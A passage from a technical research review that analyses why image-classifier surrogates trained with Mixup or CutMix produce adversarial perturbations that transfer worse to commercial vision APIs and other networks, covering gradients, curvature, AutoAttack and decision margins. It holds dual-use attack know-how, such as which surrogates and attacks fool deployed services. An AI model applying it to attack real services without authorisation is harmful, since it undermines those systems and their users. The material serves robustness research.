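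Like the simple transfer rate, this measure counts images that the target would have got wrong anyway, which makes the proportional drop look smaller. On AWS at 8/255, the standard, Mixup and CutMix surrogates all scored between 8.0% and 9.4%, so a large part of those rates may have nothing to do with the attack. The service's error rate on the clean photographs isn't published, but if it were 8%, for example, the attack would have added 5.4 points at 16/255 from the standard surrogate and 2.8 points from the other two, a drop of nearly half.

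On AWS, the targeted success rate at 16/255 was 23.8% with both standard training and Mixup, and 23.0% with CutMix. These rates are higher than the untargeted ones, although targeted attacks normally transfer less often. This is possible because a service can return labels for both the true class and the attacker's class, and an image that gets both counts as a success for the targeted attack but a failure for the untargeted one. AWS's targeted rate is therefore a poor measure of the surrogate, and its stability is not good evidence that mixing is harmless. Averaged over the three services, the targeted rate fell from 15.6% with standard training to 13.9% with Mixup and 12.4% with CutMix.

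### An apparent conflict with earlier results

In the earlier study, *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the same three commercial services and Google's, and found no strong link between augmenting the surrogate's training data and the success of the attack. Zhang, Hu and colleagues present their results as contradicting this, but the two studies differ so much in design that both sets of results can be right.

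The most important difference between the studies is the kind of augmentation they used. Mao and colleagues transformed single images by changing colours, rotating, flipping and distorting, applying each transformation with a probability of one half. Their augmentation did not include Mixup or CutMix, and every image kept its original label.

Augmentation also had less opportunity to affect Mao and colleagues' surrogates. For the object-recognition task, they trained ResNets of three depths on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 images each. They started half of these networks from weights pre-trained on all of ImageNet and retrained only the final layer, so augmentation could not change the earlier layers, which largely determine the input gradient. They trained the other half from scratch on about 4,000 images, which is very little for a ResNet.

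Finally, they pooled nine attacks, including several that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, and such perturbations transfer badly. Averaged over all the settings, untargeted attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time on AWS and 6.4% on Alibaba's service. Rates this low leave little room for a training method to reduce transfer further.

Mao and colleagues estimated the effect of each choice with a linear regression, in which each choice raises or lowers the success rate by a fixed amount. In object recognition, augmentation raised the untargeted rate by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3, and lowered the targeted rate by 0.6 points. In a second task, classifying faces as male or female, they retrained each entire pre-trained network, and augmentation still added only about one point. The choice of attack mattered far more. For untargeted attacks in object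 recognition, adding the choices of pre-training and training data to the regression raised the share of variation explained from 64.5% to 65.6%, and then adding the choice of attack raised it to 90%.

In the later experiment, Cutout is the closest match to Mao and colleagues' augmentation, since it also alters a single image and keeps the label. At 16/255, it modestly lowered the untargeted rate, from 53.8% to 48.4% on Baidu's service and from 13.4% to 13.0% on AWS. Mixup and CutMix lowered the Baidu rate by 14 and 19 points. These results are compatible with Mao and colleagues' finding that ordinary, label-preserving augmentation matters little.

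Their study challenges any general rule that augmentation harms transfer, but it provides no evidence about Mixup and CutMix in particular. Running their nine attacks on surrogates trained with and without mixing would show whether the drop persists when an attacker uses weaker or less suitable attacks.

### Convolutional surrogates other than ResNets

Mao and colleagues found that no architecture was consistently the best surrogate against commercial services. In object recognition, the depth of the ResNet changed the untargeted rate by only about 0.2 points. These results give no reason to think ResNets are unusual surrogates, but they concern transfer in general and not the effect of mixing.

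The closest evidence on mixing with other convolutional surrogates comes from Yang and colleagues, and it appears at first to contradict the drop. They trained a ResNet-18, a DenseNet-121 and a MobileNetV2, with and without CutMix, on teacher labels, the class probabilities that an already trained model assigns to an image. They then used each to attack ordinary versions of the other two architectures with the fast gradient sign method, which perturbs the image in a single step. The rates are in per cent.

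| Surrogate, trained on teacher labels | Target | Without CutMix | With CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | 74.1 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 68.2 | 87.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | 46.2 | 72.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 | 65.5 | 88.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | 41.3 | 64.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 | 59.7 | 85.7 |

When the labels came from a teacher, CutMix raised transfer in all six pairs, by 17 to 26 points. The ResNet-18 improved along with the DenseNets and MobileNets, but it got worse with ordinary CutMix labels, so the change of labels is the likelier reason for the reversal. The results therefore don't show that DenseNets and MobileNets escape the drop with ordinary labels. The similar gains across the three architectures make it more likely that they would also respond alike with ordinary labels, but this is indirect evidence, and Yang and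 colleagues ran their comparison with ordinary mixed labels on the ResNet-18.

### Vision transformers as surrogates

Earlier work found that vision transformers make worse surrogates than convolutional networks. One explanation is that existing attacks don't fully exploit transformers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose another, that the usual pre-training and heavily augmented fine-tuning make transformers worse surrogates.

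To support this, they compared public ImageNet weights for two transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which divide the image into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. The standard version of each was pre-trained and then fine-tuned with Mixup and random distortions (RandAugment). The other was trained from scratch with sharpness-aware minimization. They attacked six convolutional targets at 16/255, first with PGD and then with an attack that adds momentum and random input transformations. The table shows transfer rates in percent, averaged over the six targets.

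| Surrogate | Clean accuracy | PGD | With momentum and transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned with Mixup and RandAugment | 84.5 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware minimization | 80.2 | 60.6 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B/32, fine-tuned with Mixup and RandAugment | 80.7 | 39.3 | 65.8 |
| ViT-B/32, sharpness-aware minimization | 73.7 | 55.0 | 73.3 |

The versions trained with sharpness-aware minimization transferred better on every target with both attacks, despite being 4 to 7 points less accurate, so the way a transformer is trained affects how well it works as a surrogate. The stronger attack raised the average for the Mixup versions by 26 to 28 points, so the explanation based on weak attacks may also be right.

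The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from Mixup. The two versions of each transformer differ in

- pre-training, which only the Mixup version had;
- augmentation, since the Mixup version also had RandAugment;
- the optimiser, since only the other version used sharpness-aware minimization;
- accuracy on clean images, which may itself have some effect.

The optimiser alone could account for the whole gap. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared ResNet-50 surrogates trained without any mixing on ImageNette, and found that sharpness-aware minimization raised the average transfer rate at 16/255 from 59.1% to 86.2%. That 27-point gain is larger than any of the gaps between the transformers, which run from about 7 to 22 points. The table might look much the same if mixup had no effect on these transformers, or if it had a large effect that some other difference, such as the pre-training,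 partly offset.

A clean test would be to train the same transformer with and without Mixup, keeping the data, optimiser and other augmentation the same. This is harder than for a ResNet, because transformers trained without strong augmentation tend to be less accurate. Keeping RandAugment in both versions and using several mixing rates would help separate the effect of Mixup from that of poor training.

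### Newer published weights

The usual training recipes for DeiT and Swin, two families of vision transformer, include both Mixup and CutMix. So does the recipe for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network redesigned along the lines of a transformer. Some newer published ResNet weights were also trained with mixing. Studies of transfer attacks now regularly use such models, but mostly to compare attacks using the same weights.

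*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used a ViT-B/16 and a small Swin transformer as surrogates. Their perturbations succeeded more often on average than those from convolutional surrogates against a varied group of targets, including MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, which use neither convolutions nor attention. Perturbations crafted on the ViT-B/16 also fooled an Inception-v3 far more often than perturbations crafted on the Inception-v3 fooled the ViT-B/16. If the transformer weights came from the usual recipes, which include mixing, then a model trained with mixing can still be a useful surrogate. But the same model might have been a better surrogate without mixing, and a comparison with a different architecture can't rule that out.

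Results on newer targets have a similar limitation. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports transfer rates for many models, including ConvNeXt, DeiT and Swin. When a perturbation fails on one of these, the cause could be the architecture, mixing in the target's training, or another part of the training recipe. The CIFAR-10 results for VGG-16 suggest that mixing in the target's training is not the main obstacle, since it made little difference to transfer from a standard surrogate, but nobody has shown that this is true of transformers on ImageNet.

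A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no paper that trained a ConvNeXt, Swin or DeiT surrogate with and without mixing, or that compared older and newer ResNet weights to measure how mixing affects transfer. It also found no comparison for DenseNet or MobileNet surrogates trained with ordinary mixed labels, for transformer targets attacked from ResNets trained with and without mixing, or for targets trained on mixed images at full ImageNet scale.

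Comparing the ResNet weights would take the least compute because it requires no training. Attackers could use the result to choose which weights to download, but the comparison would not isolate the effect of mixing if the newer recipe also changed the training length, the optimiser or the other augmentation. Isolating that effect would require retraining the network with the newer recipe, leaving out only Mixup and CutMix.

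## Flattened input gradients as a cause

One natural guess about the drop in transfer is that mixing flattens the surrogate's input gradients. Mixup trains a network to change its output gradually from one image to another, so an attack that follows gradients might find little to follow. But "flattened" can mean three different things:

- The input gradient is short, so the loss rises slowly in every direction.
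- The loss has low curvature, so the gradient stays nearly the same as the image changes.
- The gradient is a poor guide to the surrogate's own mistakes, so the attack struggles even on the surrogate. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A small input gradient makes almost no difference to the usual attacks, and low curvature should improve transfer. Gradient masking could explain part of the drop in transfer on CIFAR-10, but the evidence for it is absent on ImageNette.

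### The length of the gradient

Because PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, multiplying the gradient $g$ by any positive number $c$ leaves the step unchanged:

$$\text{sign}(c\,g) = \text{sign}(g)$$

Suppose the derivatives at three pixels are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.02 on one surrogate, and 0.004, −0.001 and 0.0002 on another. With a step of 2/255, PGD raises the first and third pixels by 2 and lowers the second by 2 on both surrogates, although one gradient is a hundred times longer than the other. Momentum attacks usually divide each gradient by its length before adding it to the running sum, so the length doesn't affect their updates either.

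The gradient's length does matter if the derivatives are so small that the computer rounds them to zero, because the attack then leaves those pixels unchanged. This happens when a network is extremely confident. Mixup's mixed labels discourage extreme confidence, so rounding is more likely to hinder an attack on a surrogate with standard training than on one trained with Mixup.

### Softer predictions and the direction of the gradient

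Less confident predictions can also change which way the gradient points. Let $z_i$ be the logit of class $i$, the score that the network converts into the probability $p_i$. For an image of true class $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that raises one wrong class's logit relative to the true class's, weighted by the probability of that wrong class. A confident network usually gives one wrong class most of the remaining probability, so its term dominates the gradient. A less confident network spreads the weight more evenly across the wrong classes.

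Suppose a network classifies two-pixel images as cat, dog or truck. For one image of a cat, its logits are 7 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. The direction that raises dog relative to cat is (3, 1), and the direction that raises truck relative to cat is (1, −2). Dividing all the network's logits by 5 gives a softer copy that makes the same predictions, because it ranks the classes in the same order on every image.

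| Network | Cat | Dog | Truck | Derivative at pixel 1 | Derivative at pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% | +0.055 | +0.016 |
| Softer copy | 59.0% | 26.5% | 14.5% | +0.188 | −0.005 |

The derivative at the second pixel is positive only if dog is more than twice as probable as truck. Dog is twenty times as probable in the original network but only 1.8 times in the copy. PGD therefore raises the second pixel on the original and lowers it on the copy, even though the two networks have learned exactly the same things. The copy's gradient is also more than three times as long, so softer predictions don't necessarily mean a flatter loss.

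Mixed labels probably have a similar effect on the weights of the wrong classes, but it is unclear whether this hurts transfer. If the target model mostly confuses cats with dogs, pushing a cat image partly towards truck wastes some of the perturbation budget. But a perturbation that pushes the image away from cat in several directions at once might depend less on the particular surrogate.

An attack that uses the logits directly could settle this, such as one that reduces the gap between the cat logit and the highest other logit. Dividing every logit by 5 doesn't change the direction of that gap's gradient, so the original and the copy would give the same perturbation. If switching the attack on a Mixup surrogate from cross-entropy to such a loss restored most of the lost transfer, the softmax weights would be the main cause. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used cross-entropy for their PGD results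 and don't report a logit loss on its own.

### Mixup as a penalty on input derivatives

The idea that Mixup flattens a network has a mathematical basis. In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) showed that training with Mixup is approximately the same as standard training with extra terms that depend on the network's input derivatives.

1. They consider losses in which the label enters linearly, as it does in the cross-entropy. The loss for a label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog is then 0.7 times the loss for cat plus 0.3 times the loss for dog.
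2. This lets them regroup the training examples so that every image $x_i$ keeps its own label but moves part of the way towards another training image $r$. The moved image is $x_i + (1-\lambda)(r - x_i)$, with $\lambda$ drawn from an adjusted distribution that favours $x_i$. At the usual setting of $\alpha = 1$, the image moves a third of the way on average.
3. They expand the loss around $x_i$ to second order, which turns the effect of the move into terms in the first and second derivatives of the network's output.

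For a network with a single output $f$ and a loss of the form $h(f) - yf$, the result is

$$L_{\text{mix}} \approx L_{\text{std}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3$$

The term that most resembles flattening is

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h''(f(x_i))\; \nabla f(x_i)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)(r-x_i)^\top\big]\, \nabla f(x_i)$$

$R_2$ penalises the squared slope of the output along the directions from $x_i$ to other training images. $R_1$ contains the slope towards the average training image, and $R_3$ contains the second derivatives of the output. Both are multiplied by the prediction error at $x_i$. At $\alpha = 1$, the numerical factor is 1/3 for $R_1$ and 1/12 for $R_2$ and $R_3$.

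These terms do not shrink the gradient or the curvature uniformly. $R_2$ barely restricts the slope in directions where natural images hardly vary, and an adversarial perturbation can use those directions. $R_2$ also weakens as the network becomes more confident. For logistic regression, its weight $h''$ equals $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 when $q$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.99, a roughly 25-fold drop. In $R_3$, the prediction error is negative for one class and positive for the other, so the term favours an output that curves upwards around images of one class and downwards around images of the other, rather than a flat one.

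The derivation also relies on approximations that may not hold for the surrogates in the transfer experiments. It assumes that the output has second derivatives everywhere, but ReLU units put kinks in a ResNet's output. A second-order expansion is also reliable only for small moves, and Mixup can move an image a third of the way to another photograph. Zhang, Deng and colleagues checked the approximation by training a logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network on two-moons, a toy dataset of points in the plane. For both models, the approximate loss stayed close to the true Mixup loss. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about deep networks trained on photographs.

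*A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (2022) extends this approach to CutMix. It concludes that every method that mixes training samples regularizes input gradients and second derivatives, with a strength that depends on how it mixes the samples. It also introduces two hybrids of Mixup and CutMix, HMix and GMix. Surrogates trained with these hybrids could help show whether transfer falls as the regularization gets stronger.

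Existing results on the mixing rate offer a rough check of the same question. If a share $p$ of the training samples is mixed, all three extra terms are multiplied by $p$, so they are nine times as strong at $p = 0.9$ as at $p = 0.1$. But on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the drop in transfer is only about twice as large. The network need not respond in proportion to the penalty, so this result doesn't refute the theory, but it doesn't support it either.

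Zhang, Deng and colleagues used their result to explain why Mixup can make a network harder to attack. For logistic regression that classifies every training image correctly, they proved that the approximate Mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under attack. Lowering the Mixup loss therefore also limits the loss under attack. The result covers perturbations of up to

$$\varepsilon = R \, c \; \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$$

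per pixel. Here $c$ is a lower limit on the root-mean-square pixel value of the training images, and $R$ is the smallest absolute cosine between any training image and the model's weight vector. In high dimensions $R$ can be very small. If $c$ is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, $R$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 1, the guarantee covers 0.0017, or about 0.4/255. The transfer experiments used budgets at least ten times as large.

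The paper limits the claim to small, typically single-step attacks and leaves PGD to future work. The theorem also concerns attacks on the Mixup-trained network itself, not transfer to other models.

### Why low curvature should help the attacker

The input gradient describes how the loss changes close to the original image. Curvature determines how far that description holds. If an attacker moves a distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient, and $\sigma$ is the most the loss can curve along the way, the loss rises by at least

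$$\epsilon \, \|\nabla_x \ell\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon^2$$

If the gradient has length 2 and the attacker moves a distance of 0.5, the loss would rise by 1 without curvature. A curvature of 0.4 can reduce that rise by at most 0.05, while a curvature of 8 can eliminate it.

PGD can recompute the gradient at every step, so it still works on a highly curved surrogate, but its later steps follow curvature in the loss that the target may not share. On a surrogate with low curvature, the gradient direction at the original image remains effective across the whole perturbation budget, and any similarity it has to the target's gradient also persists. Reducing the surrogate's curvature raises the lower bound on transfer that Zhang, Hu and colleagues use.

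Their measurements agree with this. Across their surrogates, smoothness (low curvature) correlates with the transfer rate at 0.42 to 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.41 to 0.63 on ImageNette. On CIFAR-10, the correlation rises with the budget for all four targets. Against the ResNet-50, for example, it goes from 0.54 at 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255. This is what one would expect if curvature matters more the further the attack moves.

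Correlations across different training methods could have other causes, so experiments that flatten the surrogate on purpose are better evidence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did this with an input-gradient penalty, which raised the average transfer rate on ImageNette at 16/255 from 59.1% to 96.1%. A similar penalty on the derivatives of the logits raised it to 94.8%. If Mixup and CutMix flattened the surrogate in the same way, they should have raised transfer too.

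Low curvature doesn't guarantee good transfer. Adversarial training with a small budget lowers the surrogate's curvature and improves transfer, but a larger budget makes transfer worse again while curvature stays low. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty gives lower curvature than sharpness-aware minimization, yet sharpness-aware minimization transfers better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons. So mixing could flatten a surrogate and still reduce its transfer by changing something else, in which case the flattening would partly offset the drop instead of causing it.

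### The curvature of surrogates trained on mixed images

In practice, mixing doesn't reliably flatten the surrogate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, averaged over images. On CIFAR-10, Mixup and CutMix mostly raised the curvature, though not steadily as the mixing rate increased. On ImageNette, the results were erratic and varied a lot between random seeds.

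The theory of Mixup as a regularizer doesn't rule this out. It concerns the derivatives of the network's output, mainly in directions between training images, whereas the measurement finds the direction in which the loss curves most. The loss also curves because of how it turns logits into probabilities. Between the kinks, a ReLU network's logits are linear in the pixels, so all the curvature comes from that conversion. With two classes, it is

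$$\sigma = p\,(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x m\|^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true class and $m$ is the gap between the two logits. If training lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.80, the factor $p(1-p)$ rises from about 0.01 to 0.16. To keep the curvature the same, the gradient of the logit gap would have to become four times shorter. Softer predictions can therefore raise the measured curvature even when the logits themselves change more slowly.

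This kind of curvature may hinder the attacker little. In the two-class case it lies entirely along the gradient, so perturbing the image changes the gradient's length but not its direction, and PGD uses only the direction. With more classes, the weights on the wrong classes also shift as the image changes, so the direction changes too. The largest eigenvalue doesn't distinguish between these effects, so it is hard to say how much of the increase on CIFAR-10 matters for transfer.

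Higher curvature should reduce transfer, so mixing may have made the CIFAR-10 surrogate worse partly by making its loss rougher, which is the opposite of the original guess. But curvature alone doesn't predict the size of the drop. Cutout also mostly raised curvature on CIFAR-10, yet its heaviest setting lowered average transfer at 8/255 by 16 points, compared with 48 for heavy Mixup and 62 for heavy CutMix. Label smoothing, which softens the labels of unmixed images, lowered curvature on both datasets, and transfer still fell.

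On ImageNette, curvature is an even less likely explanation. Mixup and CutMix lowered the average transfer rate in every comparison there, but they raised curvature in some cases and lowered it in others, so changes in curvature can't account for the consistent drop in transfer.

A different measure also suggests that mixing makes networks rougher. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They moved test images a small fixed distance in random directions and measured how often the predicted class changed, which they call the roughness of the decision function. The roughness of Mixup-trained networks depended strongly on the share of mixed samples, and rougher networks were generally easier to attack. This measure uses only the predicted class, so it can't rise merely because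 a network has become less confident in the same predictions.

### Attacks on the mixed surrogate itself

If gradient masking caused the drop in transfer, PGD should have trouble fooling the mixed surrogate. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, who attacked their networks directly with PGD. They trained each network at ten mixing rates from 0.1 to 1, with and without classical augmentation (random rotations, colour changes and horizontal flips). They limited the perturbation to 1/255, small enough that the attack sometimes fails and differences between networks remain visible.

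Without classical augmentation, Mixup and CutMix made the networks considerably easier to fool than no augmentation did. More frequent mixing made them even easier to fool. Mistakes on clean images can't explain the result for CutMix, because the network trained with it made fewer of them than the unaugmented network.

Networks trained with Mixup or CutMix on top of classical augmentation were harder to fool than the unaugmented network, but classical augmentation alone gave a larger improvement. Adding Mixup or CutMix therefore seems to have made the networks easier to fool with PGD, both with and without classical augmentation. This is evidence against PGD failing outright on mixed surrogates, although at 1/255 the attack explores a much smaller region than in the transfer experiments.

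Other studies report that Mixup makes networks more robust. Zhang, Deng and colleagues, for example, found that it greatly improved accuracy under a single-step attack on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Both findings could be true if the gradient at the original image poorly predicts how the loss changes further away. One large step may then fail while many small steps, each with a new gradient, succeed. That would be a mild form of gradient masking. But the two studies used different datasets and training procedures, so the difference between the attacks may not explain the disagreement.

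Some robustness gains also depend on much more than mixing. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reached 60.07% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by combining CutMix with adversarial training and averaging the network's weights during training. Their result doesn't show that a surrogate trained on mixed images alone would resist PGD.

In the transfer experiments, attacks that failed on the surrogate itself are also unlikely to explain much of the drop, since the surrogate fooling rate was generally high and barely correlated with transfer. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't report that rate separately for each training method, so it could have been somewhat lower with heavy Mixup or CutMix.

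A high fooling rate on the surrogate wouldn't be conclusive either, because an image counts as a success whether the surrogate misclassifies it narrowly or with full confidence. PGD might cross the surrogate's decision boundary every time but stall just beyond it, leaving perturbations too weak to fool another network. Measuring the gap between the true class's logit and the highest wrong one on the perturbed images would show whether this happens.

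### PGD compared with AutoAttack

A stronger or more varied attack should help most where PGD's gradients are misleading. The AutoAttack results from Zhang, Hu and colleagues partly test this. The table shows untargeted transfer rates at 16/255, in per cent, with Mixup and CutMix at $p = 0.9$.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target: PGD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target: AutoAttack | ImageNette, VGG-16 target: PGD | ImageNette, VGG-16 target: AutoAttack |
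|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.8 | 83.2 | 61.7 | 61.5 |
| Mixup | 49.9 | 64.1 | 29.3 | 24.9 |
| CutMix | 29.4 | 44.4 | 19.3 | 16.6 |

For one CIFAR-10 target, the transfer gap between the standard and Mixup surrogates shrinks from 42.9 points with PGD to 19.1 with AutoAttack, and the gap for CutMix shrinks from 63.4 to 38.8. About 60% of the change comes from the mixed surrogates, which gain 14 to 15 points, and the rest comes from the standard surrogate, which loses almost 10. The other three CIFAR-10 targets show the same pattern.

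The gain for the mixed surrogates suggests that PGD doesn't find the most transferable adversarial examples they can produce. An attacker with a heavy Mixup surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 would do noticeably better with AutoAttack than with PGD. A large gap remains even with AutoAttack, especially for CutMix, so PGD's weakness could be only part of the explanation.

The loss for the standard surrogate probably has more to do with AutoAttack's purpose, which is to measure how robust a network is. In its standard form it runs several attacks in turn:

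1. a version of PGD that adapts its step size and uses the cross-entropy;
2. a similar attack that uses a ratio of differences between logits;
3. a search for the smallest perturbation that works;
4. a random search that needs no gradients.

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, and each receives only the images on which the previous ones failed. It therefore selects images that fool the surrogate, which may not be the ones that transfer best. It also doesn't perturb images that the surrogate already misclassifies. This may be why surrogates trained with sharpness-aware minimization fool the CIFAR-10 targets at least 99.7% of the time with PGD at 16/255 but only 94.0% to 94.8% with AutoAttack, just below the surrogates' clean accuracy of 95.2%. The standard surrogate misclassifies 5.6% of clean images, so the same effect could account for more than half of the drop in its success rate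 against the ResNet-50.

The order of the attacks also makes it hard to tell why the mixed surrogates improve. If the first attack fools the surrogate on nearly every image, the logit-based attack and the random search contribute almost nothing. The gain would then come from the adaptive steps of the first attack, which still uses the cross-entropy. If the first attack often fails, the later ones matter more, and misleading cross-entropy gradients become a more likely cause. Separate results for each of the four attacks would distinguish these cases.

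One comparison suggests that the labels play a part. Averaged over the four CIFAR-10 targets at 16/255, heavy label smoothing also gains from AutoAttack, rising from 69% to 76%, while heavy Cutout, which keeps one-hot labels, falls from 86% to 75%. This is consistent with softer predictions making the cross-entropy gradient a worse guide for PGD, but the methods also differ in other ways.

AutoAttack's advantage largely disappears at a smaller perturbation budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, switching to it raises the average transfer rates of the heavy Mixup and heavy CutMix surrogates by less than 3 points each. Their gaps to the standard surrogate still shrink by about 18 points, but mostly because the standard surrogate's rate falls from 81.1% to 65.7%.

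On ImageNette at 16/255, AutoAttack slightly widens the gaps for both methods on all four targets. Against VGG-16, the gap grows from 32.4 to 36.6 points for Mixup and from 42.4 to 44.9 for CutMix. The standard surrogate transfers about as well as before while the mixed surrogates' rates fall, so AutoAttack's selection of images isn't hiding an improvement in the mixed surrogates. Misleading gradients may therefore explain some of the drop on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, but on ImageNette a more varied attack recovers none of the lost transfer.

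## Altered decision margins as a cause

PGD uses the surrogate's gradients to push an image across its decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where the model's top class changes. If Mixup or CutMix training moves that boundary, a perturbation that fools the surrogate might still leave the image on the correct side of the target model's boundary.

### Pixel margins and logit margins

An image's pixel margin is the smallest change to its pixels that makes the model choose another class. Its logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. If $m(x)$ is the logit margin, and the attack limits the change to each pixel, the pixel margin is approximately

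$$\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute derivatives over all pixels. One margin can therefore grow while the other shrinks.

Mixup can shrink an image's logit margin while increasing its pixel margin, as an example with single-pixel images shows. Suppose the training set has a cat at 100 and a dog at 140, and the model must classify a new cat at 104. If standard training puts the boundary at 110 and the logit gap changes by 1 per grey level, the new cat has a pixel margin of 6 and a logit margin of 6. Mixup also trains on the values between 100 and 140, with labels mixed in proportion, so the ideal prediction falls linearly from 100% cat at 100 to 0% at 140. At 104 it is 90% cat, which gives a logit margin of only ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. But the boundary is now at 120, so the new cat's pixel margin grows to 16. The dog's pixel margin shrinks from 30 to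 20, so moving the boundary doesn't increase every image's pixel margin.

The target model receives only the perturbed image, so the surrogate's logit margin can affect transfer only by changing the perturbation. For example, softer predictions can change the direction of the cross-entropy gradient.

A larger pixel margin is no obvious handicap either. PGD keeps going after it crosses the boundary, so it can use the whole budget wherever the boundary lies. An attack that stops at the boundary would have to push further on a surrogate with a larger margin, which should help transfer. The lower bound on transfer that Zhang, Hu and colleagues use points the same way. It contains a margin-like term,

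$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \ne y} \ell(f(x'), y') - \ell(f(x), y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\epsilon^2}{\|\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\|}$$

where $\sigma$ is the surrogate's highest curvature. Any perturbation that fools the surrogate must move at least $c_F$ along its gradient, and a larger $c_F$ raises the bound. For margins to explain the drop, mixing must do more than push the boundary away. It must turn the boundary to face another way, or make PGD waste part of its budget.

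### What mixing asks of the model between two classes

In a two-pixel example, a cat image is at (100, 100) and a dog image is at (140, 140). Mixup creates images on the straight line between them, such as (120, 120), and trains the model to change its predictions linearly along that line. It constrains predictions only weakly away from such lines. An adversarial perturbation usually looks more like noise than like a faint second photograph, so it probably moves the image mostly away from these lines.

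The CutMix images here are (100, 140) and (140, 100), which are both off the line and labelled half cat, half dog. A linear model can assign equal probability to cat and dog at both points only if it gives the two pixels equal weight. On real photographs, CutMix similarly trains the model to predict each class in proportion to the area it takes up, even when most of what identifies the animal is in its face.

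### Theory of the resulting boundaries

In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) derived the predictions that minimise the Mixup loss for a very flexible model. If every mixing line through a point involves class A, and the point is always nearer the class A end, the ideal Mixup classifier assigns it to class A. Such a point can be up to half as far from class A as the nearest other class is, so Mixup can produce large pixel margins. The guarantee covers only points that mixing can produce, and adversarial examples generally aren't among them.

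Mixup can also shrink a margin until the network misclassifies a training point. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a small network on three points on a line, with the middle one in a different class from its neighbours. At $\alpha = 1$, the network gave the middle point a 15.6% probability of belonging to the wrong class. At $\alpha = 32$, where most mixtures are near half and half, that probability rose to 60.3% and the network misclassified the point. When they checked CIFAR-10, they found no mixed images close enough to images of a third class to cause this problem.

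They also found that for a linear model and random Gaussian data with many more dimensions than examples, Mixup and standard training almost always produce weights that point in the same direction. PGD would then produce identical perturbations on both models. A drop in transfer therefore requires data that doesn't meet these conditions, a nonlinear model, or both.

Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, studied a linear model on data where the boundaries differ. The two classes are Gaussian clouds with the same shape and opposite centres, so the most accurate boundary is known exactly. With unlimited data, however, standard training and Mixup both produce it. As the clouds move apart relative to their width, the weights keep growing under standard training but stay bounded under Mixup. The pixel margins are then the same, but Mixup's logit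 margins are smaller.

With limited data, standard training and Mixup find different boundaries. The number of examples standard training needs to find the best boundary grows exponentially with the separation between the classes' clouds of data points, while the number Mixup needs grows only quadratically. When classes are well separated, few examples lie near the boundary, so many boundaries fit the data perfectly. Standard training settles on one that depends mainly on the class centres and ignores the shape of the clouds, whereas Mixup adds examples in the gap between the classes.

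Altered decision margins may explain why a better classifier could be a worse surrogate. In a two-pixel example, the class centres are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the pixels have noise variances of 1 and 4 with a covariance of 1.5. The best weights are proportional to (5, −1), because the second pixel is most useful for cancelling noise in the first. If a Mixup surrogate learns these weights and a target trained on few examples learns weights of (1, 1), PGD on the surrogate attacks an image at (1, 1) by lowering the first pixel and raising the second by the same amount. The surrogate fails once the change to each pixel exceeds 0.67, but the target's logit gap stays the same at any budget because the target adds the two pixels.

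The example shows that the mechanism is possible, but it makes predictions that don't match the experiments:

- A target trained with Mixup would also learn (5, −1), and the Mixup surrogate would fool it with a smaller change than a standard surrogate needs. On CIFAR-10, the standard surrogate fooled the Mixup-trained target more often, by 15 points.
- CutMix would learn equal weights here, since Oh and Yun show that for well-separated classes its solution depends only on the centres. It would match the target and transfer perfectly, yet in practice CutMix surrogates transfer worse than Mixup ones.

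Oh and Yun warn that their CutMix result may not carry over to photographs, where the distortion might be small or even useful. The mismatch with Mixup-trained targets is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the CutMix result.

### Measurements on trained networks

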